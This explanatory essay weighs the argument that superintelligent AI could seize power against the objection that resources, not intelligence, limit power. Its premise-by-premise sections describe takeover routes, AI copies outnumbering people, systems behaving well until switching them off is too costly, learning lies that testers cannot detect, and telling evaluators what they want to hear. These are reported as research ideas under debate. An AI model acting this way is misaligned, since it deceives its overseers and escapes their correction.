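# The power argument for AI risk and the objection that resources, not their use, are the limit

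## What the argument and the objection claim

The power argument is one of the main reasons researchers give for thinking that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could endanger people. According to this argument, an AI that thought far better than any human could gain enough power to take control of the future from humans. The resource objection is that power depends mainly on the resources available, such as computers, machines, energy and laboratories, and that using the same resources more cleverly adds little power.

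Suppose a delivery firm owns ten vans that could deliver 1,000 parcels a day with perfect routes. If it now delivers 800, even the best planner can add only 200, a quarter more, and any further growth needs more vans. If it now delivers 50, because the drivers criss-cross the city and come back half full, the same planner can multiply output by twenty without buying anything. People who find the power argument convincing tend to think the world resembles the second case, while those who raise the resource objection think it resembles the first.

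### Resources and their use

Resources are whatever an agent can use. The firm has vans, drivers and fuel. An AI might have computing power, data, energy, machines, laboratories, money and the help of others. Use is what the agent does with its resources, such as how the firm plans routes, loads vans and schedules shifts.

Headroom is the most that given resources could yield, divided by what they yield now. The well-run firm has a headroom of 1,000/800, or 1.25, and the badly run one has 1,000/50, or 20. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, used the word more loosely, for the room left above human performance at a task. Noughts and crosses has none, because a careful person already plays it perfectly. She suggests that forks are about 95 percent as good as they can be, which gives a headroom of about 1.05. She expects far more headroom where people use very inefficient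 methods, as they did for arithmetic before calculators, or where thinking time limits the work. She considers it an open question whether the tasks that would matter for AI risk are more like forks or more like arithmetic, but she guesses that they have a lot of headroom.

A binding constraint is the limit that must be relaxed before output can rise. Once the well-run firm reaches 1,000 parcels a day, its vans are the binding constraint, and no planner can add more parcels until an eleventh van arrives. Vans are not the binding constraint in the firm that delivers 50, where an eleventh van, run as badly as the others, would add five parcels a day and the planner would add 950. The constraint can also change. If the firm buys vans faster than it hires drivers, the new vans sit unused. *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) excerpts an essay in which Amodei, the chief executive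 of the AI company Anthropic, made this point using the example of an air force that has run out of planes, where hiring more pilots does little. He proposed thinking about intelligence the same way, by asking what else runs short when there is plenty of it.

*(Artificial) Intelligence saturation and the future of work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) gives a formal model of the objection. It divides production into "effectors", the physical things that change the world (an arm, the shovel of an excavator), and the intelligence that directs them. More intelligence makes the effectors less wasteful, but when they reach their physical and institutional limits, further intelligence adds nothing, which the paper calls "intelligence saturation". The paper is about output and wages and does not discuss AI taking power. Saturation follows from the paper's stated assumption that physical work and intelligence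 are complements, meaning that neither can easily replace the other. If they were good substitutes, output in the model could keep growing through intelligence alone, so the model does not settle whether the objection is true.

Any estimate of headroom depends on what one treats as fixed, and for how long. With ten vans, one depot and today's parcels, the ceiling is 1,000. The ceiling is higher if the planner can also move the depot or persuade customers to collect from a locker, and over a year she can spend the extra revenue on more vans. Some of these gains come from better use of resources and some from new resources, and the line between the two is blurry. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about the firm and still report very different headroom, because one is considering a single day and the other a decade.

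### Compute, cognitive ability and power

Compute is short for computing power. Engineers measure it by the number of operations a computation takes, or by the chips someone has available. AI developers need it more directly than any other resource, both to create a system and to run it. In terms of the van example, the chips are a resource, and the software that runs on them is part of how that resource is used. Kording and Marinescu include both in "effective compute", which they define as the raw speed of the hardware multiplied by the share of that speed in actual use and by the efficiency of the algorithms.

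Chip utilization and algorithmic efficiency have different limits. A company whose chips do useful work 40 percent of the time can get at most 2.5 times as much from them by keeping them busy, since they can't be busy more than 100 percent of the time. Algorithmic efficiency has no such obvious limit. Better methods can get the same performance from fewer operations, and how far that can go is a question about AI research that we can't settle by arithmetic.

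Cognitive ability is skill at mental tasks such as reasoning, planning and learning, regardless of the tools available. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, one of the most detailed statements of the worry, takes "more intelligent than humans" to mean better at planning, learning, communicating, deducing and remembering, and explicitly rules out broader readings such as "achieving objectives". The definition is deliberately narrow because if intelligence simply meant the ability to get things done, a more intelligent AI would be more powerful by definition, and the link between intelligence and power would need no argument.

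Several writers on the sceptical side make the same distinction under other names. In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) distinguish an individual's cognitive capacity from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems with the help of things like tools. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor split intelligence into capability and power.

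Power is harder to define. Here it means the ability to bring about outcomes, including against the will of others. Grace warns that "power" and "control" are vague words in this debate, and that one side can gain control without the other losing any. Formal work often leaves other people out of the definition. In the best-known mathematical model of power-seeking, for example, power is roughly an agent's ability to reach future states that it values. Thorstad (2026) examines this model at length in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*.

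The clause about the will of others matters because a small gain in output can mean a large gain in power. Suppose two delivery firms with ten vans each compete for a town contract, and the faster firm gets all of it. A planner who raises one firm's output from 800 parcels to 900, an increase of an eighth, wins it the whole contract. Grace similarly observes that in competitive tasks in general, a cleverer player can keep beating its opponents even where cleverness does not enlarge the prize. A headroom of 1.25 therefore limits how much a planner can produce, but does not by itself limit whom the planner can beat.

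### The two positions

According to the power argument, AI systems could come to far exceed humans in cognitive ability. Cognitive ability is a large part of what lets an agent shape the world and acquire more resources. A system with far more of it than humans could therefore gain power over people, and they might be unable to stop it if its goals conflicted with theirs.

The resource objection makes two claims and needs both. The first is that people already use the important resources fairly well, so even a flawless user could get only modestly more out of them. The second is that an AI would need more resources to go further, and acquiring them takes energy, machines, time and other people's cooperation, which are also scarce. Vinding makes the second claim about machines and power plants in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*. He grants that one could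 always build more of them, but says that existing technology and energy would limit the effort. Without the second claim the objection fails, because an AI could still gain power by acquiring more resources. Similarly, a planner who can add only a quarter to the day's deliveries with her current vans is still formidable if she can persuade a bank to fund a hundred new ones.

"Power argument" and "resource objection" are not established labels. The closest standard name for the argument is the "argument from power-seeking", which Thorstad uses, but that argument is mostly about what an AI would be motivated to do, while the resource objection is about what it could do. Carlsmith also mentions Richard Ngo's "second species argument", which starts from humans' dominance over other animals. The objection has no common name. It appears in essays on AI risk, economic models and remarks by people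 in the industry, many of whom were answering some other question.

### Two stages at which resources might run short

An AI would have to become very capable before it could become powerful by thinking, and resources might run short at either stage.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent prominent statement of the worry. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio co-wrote it, as did senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. The concern is an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems do the work of AI research and compress years of progress into months or less. This would first produce extremely capable AI systems. In a separate stage, people would then probably deploy those systems to invent things and act in the world.

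They also list what could slow each stage. In the first stage, researchers need compute to run experiments and data to train systems on, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a single large training run can take three months or more. In the second, laboratory experiments take time, new materials need supply chains, and regulators need to give permission. For reasons like these, Chan and colleagues write, even AI that exceeds humans generally may not speed up technology very much. So people who take the danger seriously already grant that resources matter, but they disagree with the objectors about how much, and about how long a shortage would last.

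The first stage of the argument is what philosophers call the "singularity hypothesis", the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become many times more intelligent than the average human. Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that this idea rests on assumptions about growth that its defenders have not adequately supported.

Even if the sceptics were clearly right about that stage, much of the power argument would still hold. Carlsmith says that he puts less weight than some other writers on very rapid progress, on AI improving itself, or on one actor coming to dominate the world. If a shortage of chips meant that AI took twenty years to reach great ability instead of two, the danger he describes would still arrive, but eighteen years later. That delay could be very valuable, since people could use it to test systems and write laws.

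AI systems might also become brilliant within months and then wait years for factories, test results and permits. How much this delay matters to the argument depends on how the AI is supposed to gain power. Grace's outline of the standard case includes a fast route, in which AI destroys humanity rapidly with new technology or superior scheming, and a slow one, in which it gradually accumulates power and resources because it is better than people at getting them. A shortage of laboratories today is a fair reply to the fast route, but a sceptic of the slow route has to explain why the AI's share of the world's resources would not keep growing.

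### What the objection leaves open

The resource objection concerns what an AI could do, not what it would want. Grace treats bad goals and the ability to overpower humanity as separate gaps in the case for AI risk. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) similarly separates the premise that AI agents will tend to value power from the premise that a superhuman agent that values power would be catastrophically dangerous. The objection bears on the second premise, while Thorstad's work on power-seeking bears on the first. He points out that money would help him with many of his goals, yet he has no wish to rob a bank. Thorstad could be right about motives even if clever machines can do almost anything, and an AI that can do very little could still be thoroughly hostile.

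Someone can accept the objection and still think that AI is dangerous and that cognitive ability matters. Vinding calls greater cognitive ability "a highly significant factor" in growth and writes that AI "undoubtedly poses many serious risks", but he argues that other serious risks deserve attention too. Grace ends her list of counterarguments by calling existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, though she does not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

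Some harms need few resources. Chan and colleagues compare a virus with a vaccine. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, while people must manufacture, ship and inject every dose of the vaccine. A shortage of factories would therefore limit the vaccine more than the virus.

An AI would not have to start with nothing if someone gave it resources. If power does depend on resources, the people to watch are those who already have them. A government, for example, already has money, laboratories and an army, and Chan and colleagues worry that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one.

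## The power argument, premise by premise

The power argument has four premises:

1. AI systems will come to far exceed humans in cognitive ability.
2. An agent with far greater cognitive ability than humans can gain power over them.
3. Some of these AI systems will seek power in ways that conflict with human interests.
4. People will not stop them in time.

If all four premises are true, AI systems end up in control of the future and people can't take that control back. Writers divide the argument differently. Grace takes superhuman AI as given and reconstructs the rest in three steps: such systems will probably have goals, those goals will probably be very bad for people, and enough systems with bad goals could take control. Her first two steps correspond to premise 3, and her third combines premises 2 and 4.

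Carlsmith's argument covers the period up to 2070 and has six premises, each conditional on the ones before it. He adds that people will have strong incentives to build these systems, and that systems that never seek unwanted power will be much harder to build than systems that do but look good enough to deploy. His final premise is that humanity's permanent loss of power would be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of its long-term potential. In 2021 he gave each premise a rough probability and arrived at about 5 percent for the whole argument. He raised that to more than 10 percent a year later.

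The resource objection bears mainly on premise 2. It also bears on premise 1 if AI research itself runs short of compute.

### AI that far exceeds humans

The statistician I. J. Good (1966) gave the classic argument for premise 1 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good expected the resulting "intelligence explosion" to leave human intelligence far behind. He was hopeful about this, and opened his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He thought it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under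 control. Premises 3 and 4 amount to doubts about that condition.

One can accept premise 1 without accepting Good's intelligence explosion. Carlsmith argues for the premise from the limits of the brain, which must fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern chip runs at about two billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times faster. These figures compare components, so they don't show how much faster a machine would think, but they do make it hard to believe that human thinking is close to any physical limit.

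Carlsmith's own argument requires less than premise 1. His AI systems need only outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that "grant significant power in today's world", such as scientific research, engineering, strategy, hacking and persuasion. They must also make plans and understand what gaining power would do for them. These conditions are easier to meet than being better than people at everything, but they make part of premise 2 true by definition. Someone who agrees that such systems will exist has already agreed that skill at these tasks brings power. A defender of the resource objection would question that step, because even a brilliant engineer may have little power without a workshop.

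### Three ways cognitive ability could bring power

People often support premise 2 by pointing out that humans control the fate of chimpanzees and that the main difference between the two species is intelligence. Carlsmith finds this suggestive but "far from airtight". He notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. So a defender of the premise has to explain how extra cognitive ability turns into power. An AI might use the same resources better, win through speed and numbers, or invent new technology.

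The best-known account of better resource use is a list of skills in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, summarises the list in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. Bostrom imagined an AI that could research better AI, hack into software across the world, manipulate people, build vast wealth quickly, plan better than any human, and develop weapons that are cheap and quick to build. Apart from the AI research and the weapons, these skills are mostly ways to get more out of what already exists, such as computer networks, markets and people's willingness to be persuaded.

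The resource objection applies directly here, because the gain from better use can't exceed the headroom. In the world with little headroom that Grace describes, much better advertisements soon meet much better resistance to advertising. Incredible AI prosecutors face incredible AI defence lawyers, and the courts go on as before. Better business decisions add some value everywhere, but most products were already fulfilling much of their potential. But the advertising and courtroom examples assume that both sides have the AI. If only one side has it, that side can win outright, as the slightly faster delivery firm won the town contract.

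Karnofsky thinks that the danger doesn't require superhuman ability at all, because AI systems with roughly human skills could come to outnumber people. In his Cold Takes post he imagines that, in about 2036, someone trains an AI that can do anything a person could do working remotely from a computer. He takes his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates how much compute such an AI would need, partly by comparison with the human brain. Training it takes about 10^30 operations, and running one copy takes about 10^14 operations per second. The compute that trained the system could therefore run it for

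10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years.

Over one year, that is roughly 300 million copies working at once. Karnofsky puts this at more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, more than 100 times the US armed forces including reserves, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. He regards it as a starting point, since the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and could also research how to run more copies on the same chips.

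This argument assumes an enormous amount of compute. The compute determines the size of the workforce, and the AI only has to be as skilled as a person. Karnofsky's conclusion therefore already depends on AI having the resources, so objecting that resources matter more than cleverness doesn't answer him. A sceptic can still dispute the size of the workforce, which is the training compute divided by the compute needed to run each copy. Karnofsky says the report's central estimate is that a copy needs ten times as much compute to run, which would reduce 300 million copies to 30 million. He replies that the report's central assumptions, taken together, would give an even larger workforce, though at a later date.

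Extra compute can also be used for speed, since the same chips can run fewer copies faster. This matters for work that can't be divided up. A single copy running ten times as fast can finish a long chain of reasoning in a tenth of the time, which ten copies can't do if every step depends on the one before.

Grace thinks that whether a large AI workforce could take over the world depends on how much thinking AI systems do in total and how much of it serves their own goals. Systems that were together only slightly more capable than the mathematician John von Neumann probably couldn't do it, while systems as capable as a million present-day civilisations probably could. She also describes a world in which AI at first does a tiny share of all thinking, most of it on tasks that people have set. People would then have decades of practice at handling AI power grabs before AI did most of the world's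 thinking. Karnofsky's 300 million copies would arrive much more abruptly, but the chips would still belong to whoever trained the system, and the copies would need to turn them to their own purposes.

The remaining explanation is that AI would invent new technology, such as a decisive weapon. Grace warns against confusing what one clever individual can do with what a society can do. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with von Neumann's help, so we should not expect an AI somewhat smarter than a person to beat the project's results alone. She allows for exceptions where success depends on the few best people in a field. If the best mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty nine and nobody can solve a ten, an AI only slightly better than the best of them could surpass all of humanity by solving a ten.

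Karnofsky's 300 million copies would answer part of Grace's point, since they would outnumber the Manhattan Project's workers by about three thousand to one. But most of those workers built and operated plants to produce uranium and plutonium, which software on a server can't do by itself. The slow experiments and supply chains that Chan and colleagues list therefore hold back invention, as Carlsmith also accepts.

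The resource objection is therefore strongest against better use and invention. Resources limit how much skill can add through better use, and invention takes equipment and time that skill can't replace, although a successful invention might also make some scarce resource unnecessary. An objector to the argument from numbers has to show that AI won't have enough compute, or that the people who own the compute will keep control of it.

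### From power to do things to power over people

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) distinguishes two meanings of "power": "power-to", the capacity to do a broad range of things, and "power-over", the ability to get others to do what they otherwise wouldn't. A researcher who cures cancer and becomes rich gains power-to, and so do the patients, who are now healthy enough to do more. Having power over someone needn't harm them either, as with a good basketball coach whose team accepts her decisions. But a person under illegitimate control has lost power.

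Bales uses the distinction between power-to and power-over to expose a gap in the tempting argument that AI will gain power, that one party's gain in power is another's loss, and that people will therefore lose power. AI is usually expected to gain power because power helps with almost any goal, which is a reason to expect it to seek power-to. But the second premise holds for illegitimate power-over. Anyone making the argument therefore has to explain how an AI's growing abilities would come at people's expense.

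What people lose could also vary. Bales calls it domination when AI has illegitimate power over people, incapacitation when people can no longer build good lives for themselves, and disenfranchisement when humanity has no say in how civilisation develops. These can occur separately. For example, if AI systems settled the rest of the galaxy and left Earth to humans, people might live well and still have almost no influence over the future as a whole.

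An AI might seek control over people to use their labour, or to prevent them from switching it off or building a rival. This makes sense only if the AI is strong enough to control people but weak enough to need their labour or fear their interference, a range that Bales calls the "Goldilocks zone". Force must also work better than trade. Countries often trade rather than fight because war is expensive even for the winner, and an AI that attacked people would risk retaliation from people aided by other AI systems.

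An AI could also harm people without controlling anyone, by taking resources they need. Bales thinks this is most likely if the AI's goals cover long periods and large scales. A stock-trading system needs few resources to decide whether to make one trade in the next minute, but a system that tries to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, can always use more. Bales cites an extreme version from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2008 that an AI might neither hate nor love you, "but you are made out of atoms that it can use for something else". Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later defended the whole power argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

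If resources are the limit, as the objection claims, an AI with open-ended goals can do more only by acquiring more resources, which people may already be using. It would have little reason to take anyone else's if it could achieve everything it wanted by using its own better. Scarcity would therefore slow such an AI down but also make it compete with people. It would also give the AI some reason to cooperate, for as long as people ran the machines and laboratories it needed.

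Bales ends with ten claims that matter for whether AI's gains would severely disempower people:

- **Goals:** some AI systems are goal-driven, some of their goals are broad in scope, people can't control those goals well enough to make them safe, and the goals give the systems reasons to seek power.
- **Means:** some goal-driven systems are much more capable than humans at relevant tasks, such systems outnumber humans, and people voluntarily hand them substantial power.
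- **Circumstances:** the Goldilocks zone exists, force works better than cooperation, and AI systems seek power-to in situations where this leaves others with less.

Bales doesn't think that every claim has to be true for people to lose power, or that all of them together would guarantee it. He considers the existing arguments for them speculative and the question unsettled. Only one of the three claims about means is about how clever the systems are. The other two are about how many there are and what people give them, so his version of the argument already relies heavily on resources.

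### Whether AI would seek power

Thorstad argues that defenders of premise 3 have not shown enough. Even if power would help an agent achieve most of its goals, it doesn't follow that the agent will pursue power, let alone so much that success would permanently disempower humanity. The power argument needs this last claim, which he calls "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit". He grants that training can produce bad goals. For example, an agent rewarded when it saw few unwatered tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head. But many such examples involve very simple systems, and he doubts that capable ones would go wrong so badly. When he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Carlsmith offers the best reply. His premise requires only that some deployed systems seek power and that their efforts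 add up. He also points out that a sophisticated system would know what its testers wanted to see, whatever its real goals, so good answers are weak evidence of good goals. This reply weakens Thorstad's evidence of good behaviour, but it doesn't establish that the goals would be bad. And if only a few systems seek power, they will face opposition from people and all the other AI systems, which makes premise 4 harder to defend.

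Thorstad's criticism does not depend on the resource objection. He lists doubts about whether anyone can build sufficiently powerful systems as a separate way to resist the argument and sets them aside. Moderate doubts about premises 2 and 3 can add up to a substantial one. Someone who gave each premise an even chance, and treated them as independent, would give only a one in four chance that both are true.

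The same facts can still matter to both. Grace observes that taking over the universe would help a little with almost any goal, including her own romantic ones, but is so difficult and takes so many resources that it's virtually never worth trying. An AI might find it easier than she would, and she asks whether it would be easy enough to turn a laughable plan into the best one. If scarce resources keep a takeover difficult, fewer goals will give an AI a reason to attempt it.

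### Whether people would stop it

Carlsmith thinks people might well stop AI systems that seek power, and he expects early failures to help. Weaker systems are easier to catch, so people may see AI lie or try to escape control before any system is good enough at it to be dangerous. He doubts these "warning shots" would be enough. If developers penalise a system for lying, it may learn to tell only lies they can't detect. More capable systems would also be better at hiding their behaviour, so the warnings could stop while the problem remained. Some developers might see the danger and continue anyway for profit or advantage. He notes that scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and that climate change is still getting worse. But he also mentions that many countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents and that people have refrained from cloning humans.

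Grace argues that much of the argument for AI risk seems to apply to corporations, which have goals that differ from those of humanity, can do far more than any individual, and seek power. Yet people have mostly kept them under control. One can answer that corporations consist of people, or that they aren't intelligent enough to be a comparable threat. Grace argues that the argument should then include these differences as premises, so that others can examine them.

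Karnofsky agrees in his Cold Takes post that people's ability to switch off servers would make an AI takeover harder, but he doesn't find this very reassuring. He compares the situation to a civil war, in which a population mostly avoids doomed attacks on the government until it sees a chance to act together and win. AI systems could likewise behave well until companies and armies relied on them so much that switching them off would be very disruptive.

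Premise 4 is harder to defend if an AI needs resources, because getting them takes time and is difficult to hide. Carlsmith notes that research and manufacturing can require infrastructure that other people would notice. If an AI had to build a factory before it could threaten anyone, people would have a chance to intervene, even if the factory would eventually have made the AI unstoppable. But they would intervene only if they saw the construction as a threat, and Karnofsky expects people to do most of the work of making AI systems numerous and powerful themselves, because it is profitable.

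## Thinking ability and the ability to achieve goals

In everyday speech, "intelligence" usually means cognitive ability. Writers on AI often use it to mean the ability to achieve goals, which also depends on tools, money and allies. Critics say the power argument is persuasive partly because it switches from the first meaning to the second. AI systems keep getting better at mathematics and programming, so they are becoming more intelligent in the everyday sense. If "more intelligent" is then taken to mean "better at achieving goals", it seems to follow that AI will soon be able to achieve whatever goals it has, even without an explanation of how it would do so.

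Vinding criticises an essay by Lukas Gloor for sliding between two claims. Gloor defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, so it is true by definition that an AI with more of this ability can achieve more. The bolder claim is that an AI that reasons better can achieve more in every respect. Vinding compares the slide to a "motte and bailey", in which someone makes a bold claim, retreats to a safer one under criticism, and returns to the bold one once the critics have gone. Gloor did say that his definition differs from a high IQ because it also requires rationality and self-control. Vinding answers that these are still inside one head or one computer, while much of what people can do comes from the culture and technology outside it.

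In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls a conversation in which he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether Donald Trump was then the most intelligent person in the world. Patel notes that, by the same definition, Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived. He thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. He accepts that an AI could have a politician's skills and drives, but says developers currently make AI smarter by training it on tasks like coding, which he thinks have little to do with power.

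A reader of Patel's post replied that a single AI could combine a great physicist's grasp of technology with a politician's grasp of people, and could run as thousands of copies working together. These talents usually belong to different people, who have to find each other and cooperate. This is a good reason to think an AI could make better use of authority than any politician does, but it doesn't explain how the AI would get that authority.

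### Two definitions from AI research

Gloor took his definition of intelligence from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they collected psychologists' definitions, looked for what the definitions had in common, and arrived at their own: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

They then turned the sentence into mathematics. An agent sends actions to an environment, and the environment sends back observations and a reward. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins it should always guess one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess. An agent's overall score is a weighted sum of how well it does in every environment that a computer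 could describe:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

Here π is the agent and V(π, μ) is the total reward, at most 1, that it can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. An environment with a 3-bit description would have a weight of 1/8, and one with a 10-bit description 1/1,024. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the emphasis on a wide range of environments but rejects the preference for simple ones.

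The line between the agent and its environment matters more to the dispute about resources than the weights do. An agent's tools, money and allies are outside it, and Legg and Hutter treat even culture as part of the environment. Their formula compares agents by putting them in the same environments. Stalin's army and secret police would therefore be part of his environment. His score would depend on how well he did with them compared with someone else in the same position, and on how well he did in countless other positions. So the formal definition doesn't make Stalin a genius, though the one-sentence version does when it is applied to him together with everything he controls.

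The formula does not, however, limit the computation an agent uses to think, because that computation happens inside the agent. Other researchers have wanted a limit. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) compares Legg and Hutter's definition with Pei Wang's, which says intelligence is the capacity to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. Legg and Hutter considered such additions and called them either superfluous or wrong. They point out that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the person because its brain was smaller. This is a reasonable account of what "intelligent" means, but it allows a system to reach a very high score by using an enormous amount of compute, with no sign of this in the score.

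Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence does count the resources. In his 2008 essay *Optimization*, he first measures how hard a result was to achieve. You list all the possible outcomes, find the share that are at least as good as the one the agent achieved, and convert this share into bits, with each extra bit meaning a target half as large. Suppose a delivery firm has 1,024 possible route plans and the planner finds the best one. A random pick would succeed one time in 1,024, so the planner has exerted 10 bits of "optimization power". A one-in-a-million target takes about 20 bits. Yudkowsky then suggests measuring intelligence as optimization power divided by the resources used. Evolution has produced butterflies, which engineers still can't build, but he calls it stupid by human standards because it needed a global ecosystem and an immense amount of time.

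The economist Robin Hanson objected that dividing by resources makes little sense. He proposed using a production function, which gives a system's output on a task as a function of its inputs and features. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky admits that the division was "handwaving". He imagines one mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion operations and another that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. The ratio is the same, but the second mind is probably much better designed. He settles for ranking minds by what they can do with the same resources, without putting a number on each.

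That retreat matters because if intelligence really were optimisation power divided by resources, then optimisation power would be intelligence multiplied by resources, and ten times the intelligence would always make up for having a tenth of the resources. The resource objection is that greater intelligence can't always make up for having fewer resources, and a definition can't settle whether that is true. An advantage of Yudkowsky's approach is that it allows for an extremely intelligent AI that achieves little because it has few resources. He says that optimisation power is what matters for harm, and that an AI with only a weak ability to steer the future can't do much good or harm.

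Carlsmith's narrow definition of intelligence avoids the ambiguity between thinking ability and the ability to achieve goals. Someone who uses it still has to show that enough cognitive ability would bring power over people, which takes evidence about how much room there is for improvement and how an AI would acquire resources. Vinding's charge therefore doesn't refute the argument, but anyone who accepts the charge has to defend this step.

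### Waking up with an IQ of 200

To show how much the two meanings differ, Vinding imagines that everyone wakes up tomorrow with an IQ of 200. The average IQ is 100, and a score of 200 would be so rare that we wouldn't expect anyone alive today to have one. The exact number hardly means anything, so we can read the example as a world where everyone thinks about as well as the cleverest people in history.

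Vinding points out that on the first morning our cars would drive just as fast, we would have the same energy available, and our machines would use it just as efficiently. The work people do mainly by thinking, with the tools they already have, would change at once. Doctors looking at the same scans would miss fewer tumours. Delivery firms would have better routes within hours. Mathematicians would start solving problems that had required only paper and greater mathematical ability.

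Other changes would take months or years. People would design better engines, power stations and factories, but they would have to build them with the machines and energy they had when they woke up. Vinding accepts that this technology might grow faster than before, though he thinks physical limits leave most machines little room to become more efficient. Some things wouldn't change at all, such as the amount of energy in a litre of petrol.

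Vinding concludes that a higher IQ for everyone wouldn't immediately improve our ability to achieve goals in every respect, or improve it equally in every field. He is surely right, but Carlsmith's version of the power argument requires only that AI be better at the tasks that bring significant power.

Software fits poorly into Vinding's example, which holds technology fixed overnight, because people make software almost entirely by thinking. A programmer with an IQ of 200 could write a much better algorithm in a few hours, and every computer that ran it would do more useful work with the same chips and electricity. Engines would stay the same for years, as Vinding's phrase "our technology would stay the same" implies, but some computer programs would do so for only a few hours.

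The example also makes everyone cleverer by the same amount, so nobody gains an advantage. Suppose instead that only the people of one small town wake up with an IQ of 200. Their cars are no faster, and at first the world's total output hardly changes. But they can trade better than other people, find flaws in other people's software, win more lawsuits and persuade investors to back them. Over time they might come to own much of their neighbours' property. They might also fail, because neighbours who noticed could refuse to deal with them, and Patel's point about trust would apply. Either way, the outcome would depend very little on how efficient the world's engines were. The power argument is about a case like this, in which AI systems improve and people don't.

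### Skill with tools

Jebari and Lundborg use "techne" to mean skill with tools. In their terms, a person with a calculator, a library and a workshop has more techne than the same person without them. They observe that human intelligence hasn't changed much over historical time, while human techne has improved considerably.

In the discussion below Yudkowsky's essay on optimisation, a reader made the similar point that someone with the same genes could achieve radically more today than in the early 1900s because of what others have discovered since. Yudkowsky, who evidently wrote the reply, agreed that producing a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science as well as a crew of clever people. So both sides accept that accumulated tools and knowledge matter.

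Vinding argues that we should compare an AI with a whole society and its equipment, which would be a much harder opponent than one unaided person. Machines already far surpass any unaided human at arithmetic, and this has made people more capable, because people use the machines. An AI that took control of our power stations and aircraft would have the same ones we have now, so Vinding doubts that it would be vastly more capable than the people who already control this technology.

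Jebari and Lundborg also argue that if machines come to surpass human techne, the transition is likely to be prolonged rather than explosive. Techne, they argue, varies more from person to person than intelligence does, so machines would pass the least capable people long before the most capable. They think human organisations could keep AI under control during that time. Vinding similarly argues from chess ratings that the range of human ability is wider than people tend to assume.

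But a machine could cross even a wide range quickly if it improved fast enough. Suppose the most capable people have a thousand times as much techne as the least capable. A machine whose techne doubled every year would take about ten years to get from the bottom of the range to the top, while one whose techne doubled every month would take about ten months. To estimate how long a machine would take, we therefore need to know its rate of improvement as well as the variation among people. Techne must also vary partly because people have unequal access to equipment and training. A person without a laboratory may take years to get into one, but a company can give an AI access to its systems in a day.

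A more radical proposal is to replace the term "superintelligence" with "super-equipped intelligence", meaning the familiar kind of thinking with more speed, memory and copies. The proposal rests on the claim that any system can resolve conflicting demands in only eight ways, which nobody has shown. Even if the claim is true, a familiar kind of mind with vastly better equipment could still be dangerous, just as a human opponent is more dangerous when better armed.

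### The comparison with chimpanzees

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding rejects as deceptive the analogy that AI will be to humans what humans are to chimpanzees. Human brains are roughly three times as large as chimpanzee brains, and he grants that people do better at a wide range of mental tasks. But he thinks a few particular differences explain most of the gap in power: humans can learn language, have a strong tendency to learn from others, and are highly cooperative within their own groups.

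According to Vinding, these traits led to two changes that can happen only once. Humans gained a symbolic language in which they could record and develop knowledge, and they began to build on their ancestors' inventions. He calls each change a step from zero to one. We can already predict the motion of the planets very accurately, so a cleverer mind could improve the predictions only slightly. We already harvest hundreds of quintillions of joules of energy a year, and an AI could harvest more, but no one can repeat the change from harvesting none.

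The timing of the growth in human power supports him. The earliest humans presumably had about the same potential to learn mathematics as people today, but they had nobody to teach them. Most of the growth came much later, as cultures accumulated knowledge over thousands of years. A human brain on its own doesn't accomplish much, and someone who considers only brains, and not culture, could easily think that a clever machine would become powerful on its own too.

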